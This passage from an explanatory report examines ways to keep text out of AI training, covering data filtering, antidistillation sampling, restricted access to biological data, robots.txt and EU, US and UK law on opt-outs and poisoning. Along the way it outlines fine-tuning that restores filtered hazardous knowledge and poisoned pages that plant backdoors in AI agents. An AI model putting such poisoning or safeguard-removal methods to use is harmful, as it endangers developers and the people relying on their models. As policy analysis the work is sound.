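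*DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) alternated normal pretraining on filtered text with steps that push the model away from medical text. In a model with 1 billion parameters, an attacker needed over 20 times as many fine-tuning tokens to restore the medical knowledge as after filtering alone.

#### Models trained on biological data

Some models learn from protein or DNA sequences instead of prose. They cannot recognize a user's intent or refuse a request, so *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) argues that safety depends mostly on outside controls. The developers of ESM3, a protein model, and Evo 2, a DNA model, left many viruses out of the training data. Bloomfield and colleagues report that this made both models worse at tasks about viruses.

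Maiwald and colleagues tested this more systematically by pretraining protein models of five sizes, from 8 million to 3 billion parameters, with and without viral proteins. Removing the viral proteins and their close relatives, which made up 4.8% of the entries, barely changed performance on other proteins. It hurt performance on viral proteins more as model size increased. With increasing size, filtered models improved only 36% as much as unfiltered models at predicting the effects of mutations in viruses. But fine-tuning on the missing sequences restored the lost performance for less than $80, even in the largest model.

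The loss was also uneven across virus families, with one family accounting for about 78% of the largest model's loss in predicting viral sequences. For several others, filtering made little difference to predictions about mutations, perhaps because even the unfiltered models of this type are relatively poor at viral tasks.

*ViroBench* (2026) offers some evidence against the first assumption. It reports that a DNA model trained without any viral sequences was still highly competitive at classifying viruses. The likely reason is that the model saw viral remnants in the genomes of animals and other hosts. Classifying viruses is a different task from predicting what a mutation does, so both results can be right. Leaving out a text seems to work better for specific facts than for abilities that a model can pick up from related data.

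### Other copies of the same knowledge

A scientific finding rarely stays in one document, because other researchers summarise it in reviews, students repeat it in theses, and journalists report it. If ten documents explain a technique, and each author independently has a 90% chance of protecting their text, the chance that all ten do so is about 35%.

Small leaks can matter too. Rathi and Radford recall that GPT-2 picked up basic French from training on English pages, some of which quoted a sentence or two of French. Many scattered quotations might similarly teach a model a whole technique, even though a single quoted paragraph won't.

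Authors also can't protect work that is already public. In Axios' *AI's big biosecurity blind spot* (2026), the biosecurity researcher Jassi Pannu says that legitimate researchers should have access to risky data, but that nobody should post it online for anonymous download. According to the article, other people can fine-tune a filtered model on the data as long as it is on the web. Maiwald and colleagues say that most of the data relevant to protein models is already public. The proposal could therefore help mainly with new research, and only if authors protected it from the first preprint onwards.

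### Whom would the protection stop?

Protection may deter an ordinary model developer if removing it costs more than the text is worth, but a terrorist group or a hostile government may be willing to pay far more. Recovering text that people can read is cheap anyway. If reading a page as an image costs a tenth of a cent, reading 24,453 ten-page papers costs about $245. An attacker may need only a few of those papers and could type them out by hand.

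The attacker might not need to train a model, since the experiment with scientific abstracts suggests that pasting a readable paper into a capable model's prompt would be enough. A person could also use the paper without any AI, so keeping it out of models removes only the extra help a model would give.

At the other extreme, a careful developer would leave hazardous papers out of the training data anyway and needs only a way to recognise them. Protected text would make the most difference with a developer who collects everything and checks little, because they have no particular interest in the hazardous papers and might never notice that some were protected.

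Nobody has shown that protected text would work even in that case. In the closest experiment, O'Brien and colleagues tried to teach models false information about dual-use biology. They had a language model rewrite documents with either errors that a non-expert wouldn't notice or drastic changes, then mixed the results into the last stage of pretraining. The false documents gave no convincing improvement over filtering alone, and fine-tuning a filtered model on them often raised its score on the test of dangerous knowledge. The researchers suspect that the documents made the models familiar enough with the subject to guess better. Protected text, unlike these documents, keeps the truth for human readers, but it still covers the subject, so it can also teach a model the vocabulary and which ideas belong together.

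Protection could even interfere with a developer's filter. The filter in *Deep Ignorance* starts by searching for exact terms. ExpShield inserts invisible characters into rare words, and technical terms are often rare. If the developer didn't delete those characters first, the search would miss the terms and the document would stay in the training data.

### What useful knowledge would models lose?

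Doctors, vaccine researchers and people who defend computer networks need much of the same knowledge as attackers. In Rathi and Radford's experiments, removing medical tokens slightly reduced the model's knowledge of biology, the most closely related subject, but had no visible effect on other sciences. A developer can limit this loss by adjusting the filter and testing the result, but an author who publishes protected text can't check what happens to models trained on it. A result like TextCloak's on the medical exam would be bad for a hospital.

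*Mark, Don't Erase* (2026) proposes keeping the knowledge in the model. During continued pretraining, the developer puts a special token before hazardous sentences so that the model learns to recognise the material and can later be trained to refuse requests for it. This avoids the damage that deleting knowledge can do to related subjects. But if the model is open, an attacker could try to train the refusals away, and the knowledge would still be there.

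Unlearnable text would also cause problems for human readers, because a changed word in a technical procedure can mislead a colleague who follows it. Scientists increasingly use AI assistants to read papers, so protection that blocks these assistants hinders legitimate research. Protection that lets them read a paper also lets an attacker's assistant read it.

### Restricting access and marking documents

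Holders of hazardous data could limit who gets it instead of publishing it in an altered form. Iraola Iribarren (2026) reported for Euronews in February that more than 100 researchers were calling for safeguards on high-risk biological datasets. The same month, *Biological Data Governance in an Age of AI* (2026), an article in *Science*, proposed that governments and research funders restrict a narrow set of pathogen data and regularly review the restrictions.

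Bloomfield and colleagues give the most detailed version, with five Biosecurity Data Levels. Level 0 covers the vast majority of biological data and has no restrictions. The higher levels run from data that would teach a model general patterns in viruses to data on changes that could make potential pandemic viruses more dangerous. At level 1, users need permission and the provider logs what they do. Level 2 adds identity checks and watermarks, level 3 requires approval for the intended use, and level 4 adds screening in advance.

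At the top two levels, scientists would work in a trusted research environment. They would send their code to a secure computer that holds the data, and only checked results would leave it. Scientists could train a model there, but they couldn't remove its parameters if it was trained on the most hazardous data. Health researchers already use such environments for patient records, though not for large AI training runs.

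The plan covers only new data, and an independent board would write the rules. Bloomfield and colleagues would lift the restrictions on data about a pathogen during a serious outbreak, when fast sharing saves lives. They acknowledge that secure computers powerful enough for AI are expensive. They also acknowledge that US committees that control access to genetic data can take months to decide, so they want guaranteed deadlines and a right of appeal. NTI's *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (2026) proposes similar tiers for access to the models themselves.

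A marker string is a much simpler tool. It is a distinctive sequence of characters placed in a document to request that developers leave it out of their training data. People who write tests for AI models already put such strings in their files to keep the answers out of training sets. An author could do the same with a hazardous paper, and a cooperative developer could find it with a text search. But a marker depends on voluntary compliance, as Zhao and colleagues say of licences and crawler rules, and it doesn't protect passages copied without it. It also creates a new risk, because anyone with a copy of the web archive could search for the string and get a list of hazardous papers.

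The table compares the four controls.

| Control | Who must cooperate | What a determined actor can do | Cost to science |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protected text | Everyone who publishes the information, but no developer | Recover the text from what people can read, or put it in a prompt | Papers that are harder to use, and possibly worse medical and security models |
| Filtering by the developer | Every developer of a capable model | Fine-tune an open model on the missing text, or put it in a prompt | Models that know less about neighbouring subjects |
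| Restricted access | Data producers and archives, and in the long run most countries with large laboratories | Steal the data, abuse an approved account or repeat the research | Delays, expensive secure computers and less open sharing |
| Marker strings | Authors and every developer | Ignore the string, or use it to find hazardous papers | Almost none for readers, and the same gaps in models as with filtering |

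Restricted access is the strongest of these options for new data, because only it also keeps the data from people who shouldn't have it. Filtering is the best option for papers already on the web, although it helps only with developers who do it. The two work well together, since an attacker needs the data to undo the filtering. *BioTIER* (2026), a test of how well models refuse dangerous biology questions, similarly recommends removing one class of content from pretraining and allowing verified scientists to ask a model about another. Protected text would add little to restricted access and filtering except against careless developers, and it would make the papers harder to use.

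### When the owner is an AI company

An AI company can also be a data owner, because its models write text that other developers would like to train on. Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before they answer, and these steps, called a reasoning trace, make excellent training material. Training one model, the student, on the output of another, the teacher, is called distillation. Distillation can spread dangerous capabilities because the student often gains the teacher's skills without its safety training, as Hartman, Choraria and colleagues (2026) point out in *Hiding in Plain Sight*. The student may then answer questions that the teacher refuses.

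Savani, Trockman and colleagues (2025), in *Antidistillation Sampling*, proposed a way to make the traces harmful to a student. The company doesn't know what the student will be, so it uses a surrogate with parameters θ_P. It measures the surrogate's loss ℓ on a set of problems and calculates the gradient, the direction in which the parameters would have to move for the loss to rise fastest. It then makes a second copy of the surrogate, shifted slightly in that direction, which is a little worse at the problems. Each time the teacher is about to write a token, both copies score every candidate x:

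$$\hat\Delta(x)=\frac{\log p(x;\theta_P+\epsilon\nabla\ell(\theta_P))-\log p(x;\theta_P)}{\epsilon},$$

where p is the probability of x given the text so far and ε is the size of the shift. If the worse copy finds a token more likely than the original does, training on that token should push a student towards being worse as well. The teacher therefore favours such tokens and picks x with a probability proportional to

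$$\exp\Big(\frac{\log p_T(x)}{\tau}+\lambda\,\hat\Delta(x)\Big).$$

p_T is the teacher's normal probability, τ controls how random its choices are, and λ sets the strength of the protection. Suppose the teacher normally gives two tokens probabilities of 60% and 40%. If τ is 1 and the protection term is 0 for the first token and 1 for the second, the second token's probability rises to 64%.

In one comparison on mathematics problems, the teacher still got 70% right, while the student did worse after training than before. Savani and colleagues could also spoil the traces by making the teacher's choices more random, but the student then fell below its starting score only when the teacher's accuracy dropped to 20%.

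#### Worse traces for paying customers

A trace can be damaged even when the final answer is correct. Hartman and colleagues found that antidistillation sampling often produced ungrammatical sentences, nonsense words and endless repetition. *Conflict-Aware Logit Adapters for Utility-Preserving Anti-Distillation* (2026) describes traces that switch to another language in the middle of an English problem. This damage makes the model less useful to customers who want to check its reasoning, and a copier can recognise the damaged traces and throw them away.

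Several later methods try to keep the traces readable. *Information-Preserving Reformulation of Reasoning Traces for Antidistillation* (2025) rewrites each trace after the model has finished, aiming to keep the information a person needs. Hartman and colleagues instead delete a few of the sentences that the model attends to most later in the trace, starting with those in which it plans or checks its work. Most of the calculations and the final answer remain. Student models trained on the shortened traces did worse on several tests, including mathematics.

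*Antidistillation is Cheap* (2026) changes the style of the traces, and the changes still hindered student models after a paraphrasing program had reworded the text. The program is older and mainly swaps words and reorders sentences, so the result is little evidence of whether the changes would hinder a copier who has a modern language model rewrite everything.

#### Copiers who keep training

*What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?* (2026) warns that a defence can work against one kind of copier and fail against another. Most researchers test the student straight after distillation, but a real competitor would probably then use reinforcement learning, rewarding the student for correct answers. Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues added this step in *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* (2026). They tested antidistillation sampling at three strengths,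 which lowered the teacher's own accuracy by 10%, 30% and 86%.

All three settings held the student back at first. After reinforcement learning, students trained on traces from the two weaker settings had almost caught up with one trained on normal traces. They also did better than a model trained only with reinforcement learning, so the protected traces still helped the copier. The strongest setting kept its effect, but only because the teacher had become so bad that no customer would want it.

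Many companies now show users a summary instead of the full trace. Javaheri and colleagues found that the summaries and answers contained enough information for a student model, after reinforcement learning, to do about as well as one trained on full traces. Their students had at most 3 billion parameters and learned only mathematics, so the results may not hold for larger models or other skills. *The Distillation Game* (2026) also found that students learned from summaries, and it recommends testing defences against copiers who select and reweight what they collect.

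Javaheri and colleagues doubt that altering individual answers can ever work, because an answer that helps a customer also helps someone copying the model. They think refusing to answer makes more sense in a hazardous field. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 refuses cybersecurity questions, which reportedly stopped a competitor from copying its cybersecurity skills. A company can also look for suspicious patterns across many requests, although copiers spread their requests over many accounts. Someone who publishes a hazardous paper on the open web can neither refuse requests nor look for patterns in them, because anyone can download the paper without asking.

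## What can an owner already refuse by law or by signal?

The owner of a public website can give crawlers an opt-out signal, a machine-readable statement that trainers may not use a text. The signal doesn't change the text for readers, so it avoids most of the problems of cloaks and changed words. But it works only if trainers choose to obey it or the law makes them.

### Ways to state a refusal

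Since 1994, website owners have used robots.txt, a text file at a site's root address, to list which crawlers should stay away from which pages. Owners can ask OpenAI's training crawler to skip a whole site with two lines, "User-agent: GPTBot" and "Disallow: /". These rules cover fetching pages, not what happens to the text afterwards. If a site disallows GPTBot but allows CCBot, Common Crawl's crawler, developers who train on Common Crawl's archive can still get the site's text.

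The large AI companies now give their crawlers different names for different jobs. OpenAI uses GPTBot for training, OAI-SearchBot for search and ChatGPT-User for pages that a user asks to see, so an owner can refuse training and still appear in search answers. Few startups in one recent survey do this. Mehri, Ebadi and colleagues (2026), in *AI Crawler Access for AEO and GEO*, read the robots.txt rules of 569 startup websites on 7 October 2026. On 467 of them, the rules named no AI crawler. Eighteen blocked at least one training crawler, and 15 of those did not block the AI search crawlers. These numbers are a poor guide to publishers, who block AI crawlers far more often, because startups want people to find them.

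Several newer formats let owners state how others may use a text, as well as who may fetch it. Cloudflare's Content-Signal, a line in robots.txt, has separate settings for search, AI input and AI training. Mehri and colleagues found it on 26 of the 569 sites. Really Simple Licensing (2025) lets a site publish terms such as a price per crawl. *terms.txt* (2026) proposes a similar protocol for consent and payment, on the grounds that robots.txt can express a preference but can't function as a licensing system. Creative Commons, the organisation behind the best-known free licences, proposed CC signals in 2025 for people who don't mind AI training but want something in return, such as credit or a contribution to the project that produced the data.

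A common standard would help, because a crawler can't obey a signal it doesn't recognise. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's technical standards, has a working group on AI preferences, but progress has been slow. By March 2026 the group had removed many of the contentious terms from its vocabulary, according to its minutes (IETF, 2026). The August draft of *AI Preference Vocabulary* (Keller and Thomson, 2026) still carries a notice that it does not reflect consensus. The companion draft, on how to attach a preference to a web page, had expired by mid-2026, according to the IETF's *AI Preferences (aipref)* page.

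### How far crawlers obey

Kim, Bock and colleagues (2025), in *Scrapers selectively respect robots.txt directives*, ran the largest controlled test of whether crawlers obey these rules. They collected 3.9 million requests to 36 websites at their university in early 2025. On one busy site, they used four versions of robots.txt for two weeks each. The first had almost no restrictions. The second asked bots to wait 30 seconds between pages, the third allowed most bots into only one section, and the fourth asked most bots to stay out altogether. The table shows average compliance for some of the categories:

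| Type of bot | 30-second wait | One section only | Stay out |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI assistants | 91% | 13% | 100% |
| AI data scrapers | 56% | 35% | 77% |
| AI search crawlers | 90% | 67% | 35% |
| Search optimisation tools | 65% | 83% | 64% |
| Browsers run by a program | 4% | 28% | 1% |
| Average of all nine categories | 62% | 31% | 26% |

Kim and colleagues conclude that bots are less likely to comply with stricter rules, but the columns aren't really comparable. Many bots already left 30 seconds between pages before anyone asked them to, and a bot that made a single visit counted as complying with that delay. For the full ban, compliance is the share of a bot's requests that went to robots.txt itself, the only file it was still allowed to fetch. The averages also give more weight to bots that make more requests. Bots that ignore the ban make more requests than bots that read it and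 leave, so the averages may understate how many bots comply.

For an owner who wants to stay out of training data, the behavior of individual bots matters more than the averages. GPTBot, Anthropic's ClaudeBot and Amazonbot all made notable efforts to comply, but 15 of the 47 bots in the full-ban experiment never checked robots.txt while the ban was in place. Some bots also identify themselves as a crawler that sites are more likely to allow. *terms.txt* recounts that in August 2025 Cloudflare documented the search company Perplexity using undeclared names and changing networks to fetch pages from sites that had refused its declared crawler. Refusing through robots.txt therefore seems to work on several of the best-known training crawlers, but a single crawler that ignores the refusal can still copy an essay. The university logs are nearly two years old, and Mehri and colleagues measured only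 what sites request, not what crawlers do.

### European Union: training is allowed unless the owner objects

Copyright lets an author control copying, and a trainer has to copy a page to train on it. In the EU, Article 4 of the 2019 copyright directive makes an exception for text and data mining, or automated analysis to find things like patterns and correlations. Anyone with lawful access to a work may copy it for this purpose unless the rightholder has expressly reserved that right. For online content, the reservation should be machine-readable. Owners can't opt out of a separate exception, in Article 3, for scientific research by universities and similar institutions.

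The EU's highest court has not yet decided whether Article 4 covers the training of language models. Its first case on generative AI arose when Like Company, a Hungarian publisher, sued Google over the chatbot Gemini. Szpunar (2026), in *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar*, advised the court on 3 November not to answer the questions about training, because nothing showed that Google had trained Gemini on the publisher's articles. His provisional view was that training does involve copying protected works, but that the mining exception generally permits it. His opinion doesn't bind the judges. Bonadio (2026), in *Preserving balance in the EU digital single market*, argues that training as such isn't reproduction, and that even if it were, Article 4 would allow it unless the owner had validly reserved their rights.

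Szpunar was less favourable to chatbots that fetch an article to answer a question. According to the CJEU's press release, *Conclusiones del Abogado General ante el Tribunal de Justicia* (2026), whether this infringes a press publisher's rights depends on how the chatbot got the article and what it does with it. Bypassing a paywall or another effective technical measure counts against the provider, as does reusing the article's wording so recognisably that the user no longer needs to read the original. Repeating only the facts is allowed. If the court agrees, publishers would have some protection against chatbots retelling the day's news, which altering an article's wording can't prevent.

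In a second opinion that month, Szpunar considered a Belgian law that makes online services negotiate with publishers over payment. He accepted such procedures in principle, on the condition that publishers can still refuse the use of their work, according to the CJEU's *Advocate General Szpunar examines the compatibility with EU law of Belgian legislation* (2026).

#### What counts as a reservation

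"No AI training" in a site's terms of use is clear to a person. Mondaq's *AI and the Redefinition of Law in Code* draws two readings of the directive from decisions in Hamburg and Amsterdam, one treating a reservation as a declaration to people and the other as an instruction to machines. In the Hamburg case, a photographer objected to the use of his picture in a training dataset. The lower court was inclined in 2024 to accept a notice in ordinary language, since AI can read it. The appeal court held in December 2025 that the notice had not been machine-readable by the standards of 2021, when the defendant downloaded the picture. The same notice might therefore be valid for a recent crawl even if it was invalid for an older one.

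Even a correct signal may cover too few companies. A robots.txt file that disallows GPTBot, OpenAI's crawler, doesn't clearly reserve the owner's rights against a company whose crawler it doesn't name.

#### What the AI Act adds

Article 53 of the EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, as REVERA's *EU Court to Consider Lawfulness of AI Training on Copyrighted Works* notes. The policy must cover how they identify and respect reservations of rights. This duty has applied to new models since August 2025. Developers who sign the accompanying code of practice also promise to follow robots.txt and not to circumvent effective technical measures such as paywalls.

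Developers must also publish a summary of their training data. Under the official template, they must list the largest 10% of the domains they scraped, measured by the amount of content, though small companies can list fewer. A national newspaper may appear on that list, but a personal blog almost certainly won't. Owners can't tell from the summary whether a model trained on a particular page.

The technology industry opposes stricter rules on signals. Wham (2026), in *Copyright & AI*, says the opt-out mechanisms that the European Commission might require are ineffective and favours international standards. Owners could wait a long time for such standards, given the state of the IETF drafts.

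#### Objecting as the person described

Data protection law gives rights to the people a text describes, whoever wrote it. The board of European data protection authorities (EDPB) took comments until 30 October on its draft *Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping in the context of generative AI* (2026). According to the law firm Reed Smith's *EDPB Web Scraping Guidelines for AI*, the board considers consent unworkable for scraping at scale. A developer will usually have to claim a "legitimate interest" instead, which means showing that its purpose is lawful, that it needs the data, and that people's rights don't outweigh its interest.

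When a developer relies on legitimate interest, people can object to the use of their data on grounds relating to their own situation. The developer must then stop using the data unless it has compelling reasons to continue. In the EDPB's draft guidelines, the measures that can tip the balance in the developer's favour include offering an opt-out registry, excluding pages behind a login and deleting data promptly. A developer that takes none of these measures can't rely on legitimate interest, according to REVERA's *EDPB Opens Public Consultation on Web Scraping Guidelines for Generative AI*.

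Opt-out signals also affect the balance, because it takes people's expectations into account. Slaughter and May's *Caught in the web* says those expectations depend partly on whether a site uses robots.txt or CAPTCHAs (puzzles meant to keep bots out). Timing is a bigger problem because developers can't easily make a model unlearn something, which the board itself admits, according to Privacy World's *Regulating the Irreversible* (2026). An objection before collection can keep a person's data out, but an objection after training may only get it removed from the next dataset or filtered from the model's answers.

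### United States: no general right to opt out

US copyright law has no equivalent of Article 4. Developers rely on fair use, a defence that courts apply case by case, weighing factors such as the purpose of the copying and its effect on the market for the work. An author can't use a signal to forbid training that is fair use, and a developer needs permission for training that isn't, even if the author never posted a signal. A refusal may still help show that an infringement was deliberate.

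In June 2025, two federal judges in California ruled on training language models with books. Techdirt's *Judge Alsup* (2025) reports that the judge in Bartz v. Anthropic found that training was fair use but that keeping a library of pirated books was not. In Kadrey v. Meta, the judge ruled for Meta largely because the authors had offered too little evidence of harm to their market. EconoTimes' *U.S. Courts Limited AI Training Fair-Use Rulings to Case Records* (2026) stresses that both rulings depended on the facts of the case.

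Anthropic settled the authors' remaining claims for $1.5 billion, and the court approved the settlement in July 2026, according to Mills (2026), in *AI Training Fair Use Blocked Where Licensing Markets Exist*. That is about $3,000 for each of nearly half a million books, before legal fees. The money compensates for pirated copies, not for training, so the settlement gives authors no right to refuse training on legally acquired books. It also left out books not registered with the US Copyright Office in time, and few bloggers register their posts.

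On 29 September 2026, the Third Circuit, a federal appeals court, rejected the fair use defence of Ross Intelligence, which had trained a legal search tool on a competitor's editorial work. According to TechSpot's *A court just ruled that training an AI on someone else's editorial* (2026), the tool found relevant passages in court opinions rather than writing new text as a chatbot does. Mills reads the decision broadly, to mean that training is not fair use wherever a licensing market exists or is emerging. If other courts adopt that reading, publishers who already sell licences would benefit most. The decision binds only federal courts in Pennsylvania, New Jersey, Delaware and the US Virgin Islands.

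The next major decision may come from New York, where a federal court has combined many of the cases against OpenAI. In an October brief, the Copyright Alliance (2026), which represents rightholders, argues that training has no new purpose that would justify the copying and that licensing markets for training data already exist. *AI and Copyrights* (CCIA, 2026) presents the technology industry's view that training is fair use, and calls the New York litigation the most important opportunity so far to settle the question. US law was still unsettled in early November, according to *Where US Courts Stand on AI Training* (Williams, 2026).

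### United Kingdom: permission in principle

On paper, British owners have a stronger right to refuse than owners in the EU. The UK's exception for text and data mining covers only non-commercial research, so a company that copies articles in the UK to train a commercial model generally needs permission, even if the owner has not opted out. In late 2024 the government proposed to replace this with an exception like the EU's. It has since rejected the opt-out plan and turned to market licensing, according to the consultancy Tech Jacks Solutions.

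The right is hard to use because UK copyright covers only copying in the UK, and most large developers train their models elsewhere. The photo agency Getty Images dropped its training claim against the image-generator company Stability AI during their 2025 trial because it had no evidence that the training took place in the UK.

### Is a text cloak a lock?

Many countries ban breaking digital locks on copyrighted works. If a text cloak counts as such a lock, decoding it could be unlawful even when the training itself is fair use. US appeals courts disagree about whether breaking a lock is unlawful when it leads to no infringement, but an owner could at least bring a claim separate from one for infringement.

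A judge has ruled that robots.txt files are not access controls under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA). Ziff Davis, which publishes CNET, Mashable and other sites, argued that OpenAI had circumvented its robots.txt files. Stein (2025), in *Opinion & Order*, dismissed the claim, comparing the files to a sign that asks visitors to keep off the grass. Under the DMCA, an access control must require some information, process or treatment before anyone can reach the work, but a crawler can reach a page by ignoring robots.txt. Stein also refused to let Ziff Davis add allegations about industry practice and OpenAI's own understanding of the files. *Ziff Davis v OpenAI*, on Barry Sookman's blog, calls the dismissal the first ruling of its kind in AI copyright litigation.

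Sans AI, which replaces letters with arbitrary codes, comes much closer to the legal definition of an access control. A scraper that downloads the page gets no readable article until it applies the information in the font. Someone would have to build a decoder deliberately, and the DMCA's definition of circumvention lists descrambling a scrambled work first. Encryption on film DVDs counts as an access control under US law even though millions of players contain the keys.

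But a DVD player maker needs a licence to use the keys, while Sans AI sends the font to anyone who opens the page. In 2004, the appeals court in Lexmark v. Static Control reasoned that a lock on a house's back door doesn't control access if the front door has no lock. A defendant could make the same argument about a page that every browser can display. The owner's case would be even harder if the trainer took a screenshot, because the program would then read the page as the owner meant people to read it.

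A cloak also does more to stop copying than to stop access. The US DMCA forbids circumventing access controls, but for copy controls it forbids only making and supplying circumvention tools. If a court saw the font as a copy control, a trainer who used a private decoder might not violate the rules on circumvention, but someone who distributed a decoder might.

EU law is better for owners on this point because it protects measures that restrict unauthorised copying as well as access. Its examples include "encryption, scrambling or other transformation of the work". Szpunar's opinion also refers to measures designed to restrict either access to a publication or its extraction. But the measure must be effective, and the copying must be unauthorised. An owner who uses a font without reserving the right to text and data mining may be blocking mining that the law allows. Universities can mine lawfully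 accessible text for research even after an owner opts out, so they could complain that a cloak stops them exercising that right.

The other protections in this field have weaker claims:

| Protection | Argument that it is a lock | Argument against |
|---|---|---|
| ShieldFont | The real words are encrypted, and a program must solve a puzzle to unlock them | The page offers the puzzle to every visitor, and a screenshot avoids it |
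| Invisible characters (ExpShield) | A trainer has to delete them to get clean text | The real words are already in the code |
| Changed words (RegText, TextCloak) | Almost none | The page contains no hidden original to unlock |

No court appears to have ruled on any of these tools. The lawsuit that Canadian news publishers filed against Anthropic in October 2026 may help clarify the law. Mills reports that it includes DMCA circumvention claims.

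#### A cloak as an opt-out signal

The cloak itself probably doesn't count as a reservation under EU law, because the directive requires an express reservation and scrambled letters don't state one. An owner could argue that no developer who finds a page of meaningless codes can honestly believe that the publisher welcomes mining, but the codes could just as well be a technical fault. ShieldFont's decoy words are an even weaker signal of refusal, because they look like ordinary prose to a crawler.

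Sans AI's hidden English notice, which reserves data mining rights, is much more likely than the font to count as a valid reservation, at least in a court that accepts reservations written in ordinary language. An owner could put the same notice on a page with an ordinary font, preferably with a robots.txt rule, and get the same legal effect without shutting out people who use screen readers.

In the US, removing such a notice may also give the owner a claim under the DMCA, which restricts the removal of copyright management information, including the author's name and the terms of use. When a court dismissed Ziff Davis's robots.txt claim against OpenAI, it allowed the company's claims that OpenAI removed such information and distributed copies without it to proceed. To succeed, an owner would have to show that the trainer knew, or had reason to know, that the removal would help with or conceal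 infringement. This is difficult to prove if an automatic clean-up program deletes hidden text on every page.

### Could poisoning make the owner liable?

Poisoning reverses the legal risk, because the trainer might sue the owner. No court appears to have decided whether someone who publishes poisoned text is liable for damage to a model. Under general legal rules, liability probably depends on the kind of poison and who is harmed.

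The US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act makes it a crime to knowingly transmit information and thereby intentionally damage a computer without authorisation. Damage includes harm to the integrity of a program or data. A prosecutor could argue that a poisoned page is information, that the website transmits it to the crawler, and that a corrupted model is a damaged program. The UK's Computer Misuse Act covers unauthorised acts intended to impair a program or the reliability of data, including acts a person causes others to do.

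The owner would reply that the trainer took the page from the website and chose to train on it, and that the owner never entered the trainer's computer. This reply is strong for nonsense text on the owner's own site but weaker for a backdoor that makes an AI agent run commands on a stranger's machine, which looks much more like ordinary malware. Intent would matter in either case. Poison Fountain's public statement that it wants to damage AI systems would help a prosecutor, while an owner who set a trap to slow an abusive crawler could point to a defensive purpose.

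#### Contract and tort

Contract law matters most when the trainer has permission. A publisher that sells its archive for training and delivers poisoned articles would probably breach the contract, and might commit fraud if it had described the data as clean. A person who posts poisoned text on someone else's platform may break the platform's rules. A scraper without permission would find it harder to sue the owner for breach, because it usually has no agreement with the site about the quality of its text.

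Owners also want to use contract law against crawlers. Frankfurt Kurnit's *Is Your Site's Robots.txt Giving Content to AI Models for Free* lists breach of contract and circumvention as the two main theories for enforcing robots.txt. To claim breach of contract, the owner would need to show that the crawler's operator had agreed to the terms. Federal copyright law may also override the claim, as it did with Ziff Davis's claim that OpenAI had unjustly enriched itself.

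In tort, the developer's own losses may matter less than harm to other people. If a poisoned medical page led a chatbot to recommend a dangerous dose, the patient could argue that the page's owner should have foreseen the harm. The owner would respond that the developer chose the data and released the model without catching the error. A court might find both partly responsible, or decide that the patient can't prove that one page caused the chatbot's answer.

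#### What a warning changes

Two English cases show how a warning can affect liability for a trap. In Ilott v Wilkes (1820), a trespasser who knew that the landowner had set spring guns could not recover damages. In Bird v Holbrook (1828), the owner of a walled garden, who had put up no notice, had to compensate a young man shot by his spring gun. Parliament had restricted spring guns by then. The law takes injuries to people far more seriously than a spoiled model, so these cases are only a loose guide for data owners.

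An owner who writes "these pages contain false data, do not use them for training" makes it harder for the trainer to complain of deception. But the warning is also evidence that the owner expected the data to cause harm, and it doesn't protect a chatbot user who never sees it.

If the owner places the poison only in a section that robots.txt forbids, crawlers that obey the file will never collect it. That would help the owner argue that the trap was aimed at scrapers that ignored a clear refusal, but it wouldn't necessarily give the owner permission to damage the scrapers' computers. Judge Stein compared ignoring robots.txt to walking on the grass despite a sign, which isn't breaking in and doesn't entitle the gardener to injure the walker.

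### One forum post, four people

So far the "owner" has been one person, but a single page often involves several people with different rights. Suppose Anna, who lives in Ireland, posts on a carers' forum run by an Irish company. She describes how her brother Tom responded to an epilepsy drug and pastes in a paragraph from a newspaper. Under the forum's terms, she keeps her copyright but lets the company host her posts and license them to others. A developer in the EU then crawls the forum to train a commercial model.

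| Who | What they can refuse | What they can't control |
|---|---|---|
| Anna, the author | Mining of her own words, unless her agreement with the forum allows it, and use of personal data about herself | The forum's robots.txt file |
| Tom, the person described | Use of personal data about him | The copyright in the post |
| The forum company | Access to its server | Tom's data protection rights and the newspaper's copyright |
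| The newspaper | Mining of its paragraph | Whether a copy on the forum carries its refusal |

If the company sells the developer a licence, Anna's later objection may not stop the use of her words, because she accepted the forum's terms. She can still object to the use of her personal data. The licence doesn't decide whether the developer may use information about Tom, who never accepted any terms. His epilepsy is health data, which a developer may not use without a specific legal ground. One such ground covers data that people have clearly made public themselves, but Anna published this information, not Tom. The draft European guidelines adapt an earlier ruling about search engines to cases like his, where scrapers can hardly avoid collecting sensitive data. He may still have to find the post and contact the developer before it takes any action.

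Suppose instead that the company blocks all AI crawlers. Anna might be unhappy about that too, if she wrote the post so that other families could find her advice and many of them now ask chatbots. She can republish it on her own site with a signal that allows training. That would let her decide instead of the forum, but it would expose Tom's health data a second time.

The newspaper's refusal probably doesn't cover copies of its paragraph on other sites. Its robots.txt file applies only to its own site, and the developer finds the paragraph on a forum that may have no restrictions. The newspaper could argue that it reserved its rights for the article wherever the text appears. The developer would answer that its crawler found no machine-readable notice of that reservation on the forum.

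Anna could also try to protect the post herself. She can't choose the forum's font, but she could put invisible characters inside the words if the forum's software keeps them. Adding a false dose to poison a model would be dangerous, because another carer might follow it.

In the US, most of these rights would be weaker or missing. Anna would have no statutory right to opt out of training and would have to register her copyright before suing for infringement. Tom would depend on a patchwork of state privacy laws, many of which exclude publicly available information.

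If Anna deletes the post, the forum can stop showing it, but replies that quote it may stay online. The developer may also have obtained the page from an archive that saved it months earlier, when the forum's robots.txt file still allowed all crawlers.

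## Should owners cloak or poison their text?

An owner can be legally free to cloak a text and still be wrong to do it. Most people who defend these tools appeal to consent, and their argument has three premises:

1. Publishing a text for people to read is not agreeing to let anyone train a model on it.
2. Training on it without agreement wrongs the owner.
3. Owners may defend themselves against a wrong by harmless means.

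If all three are true, owners may cloak their text. Whether they may also poison it depends mostly on the word "harmless".

### Is training like reading?

Mantia (2024) argues in *Training AI* that the "public" in "public web" means free to access, not free to use. Much of the text also predates chatbots, so its authors couldn't have had training in mind. *Don’t train your model on my novel* reports that a sizeable minority of recent novels carry a statement on the copyright page forbidding AI training. These statements probably have no legal force, but they make it clear that the novelists did not agree to training.

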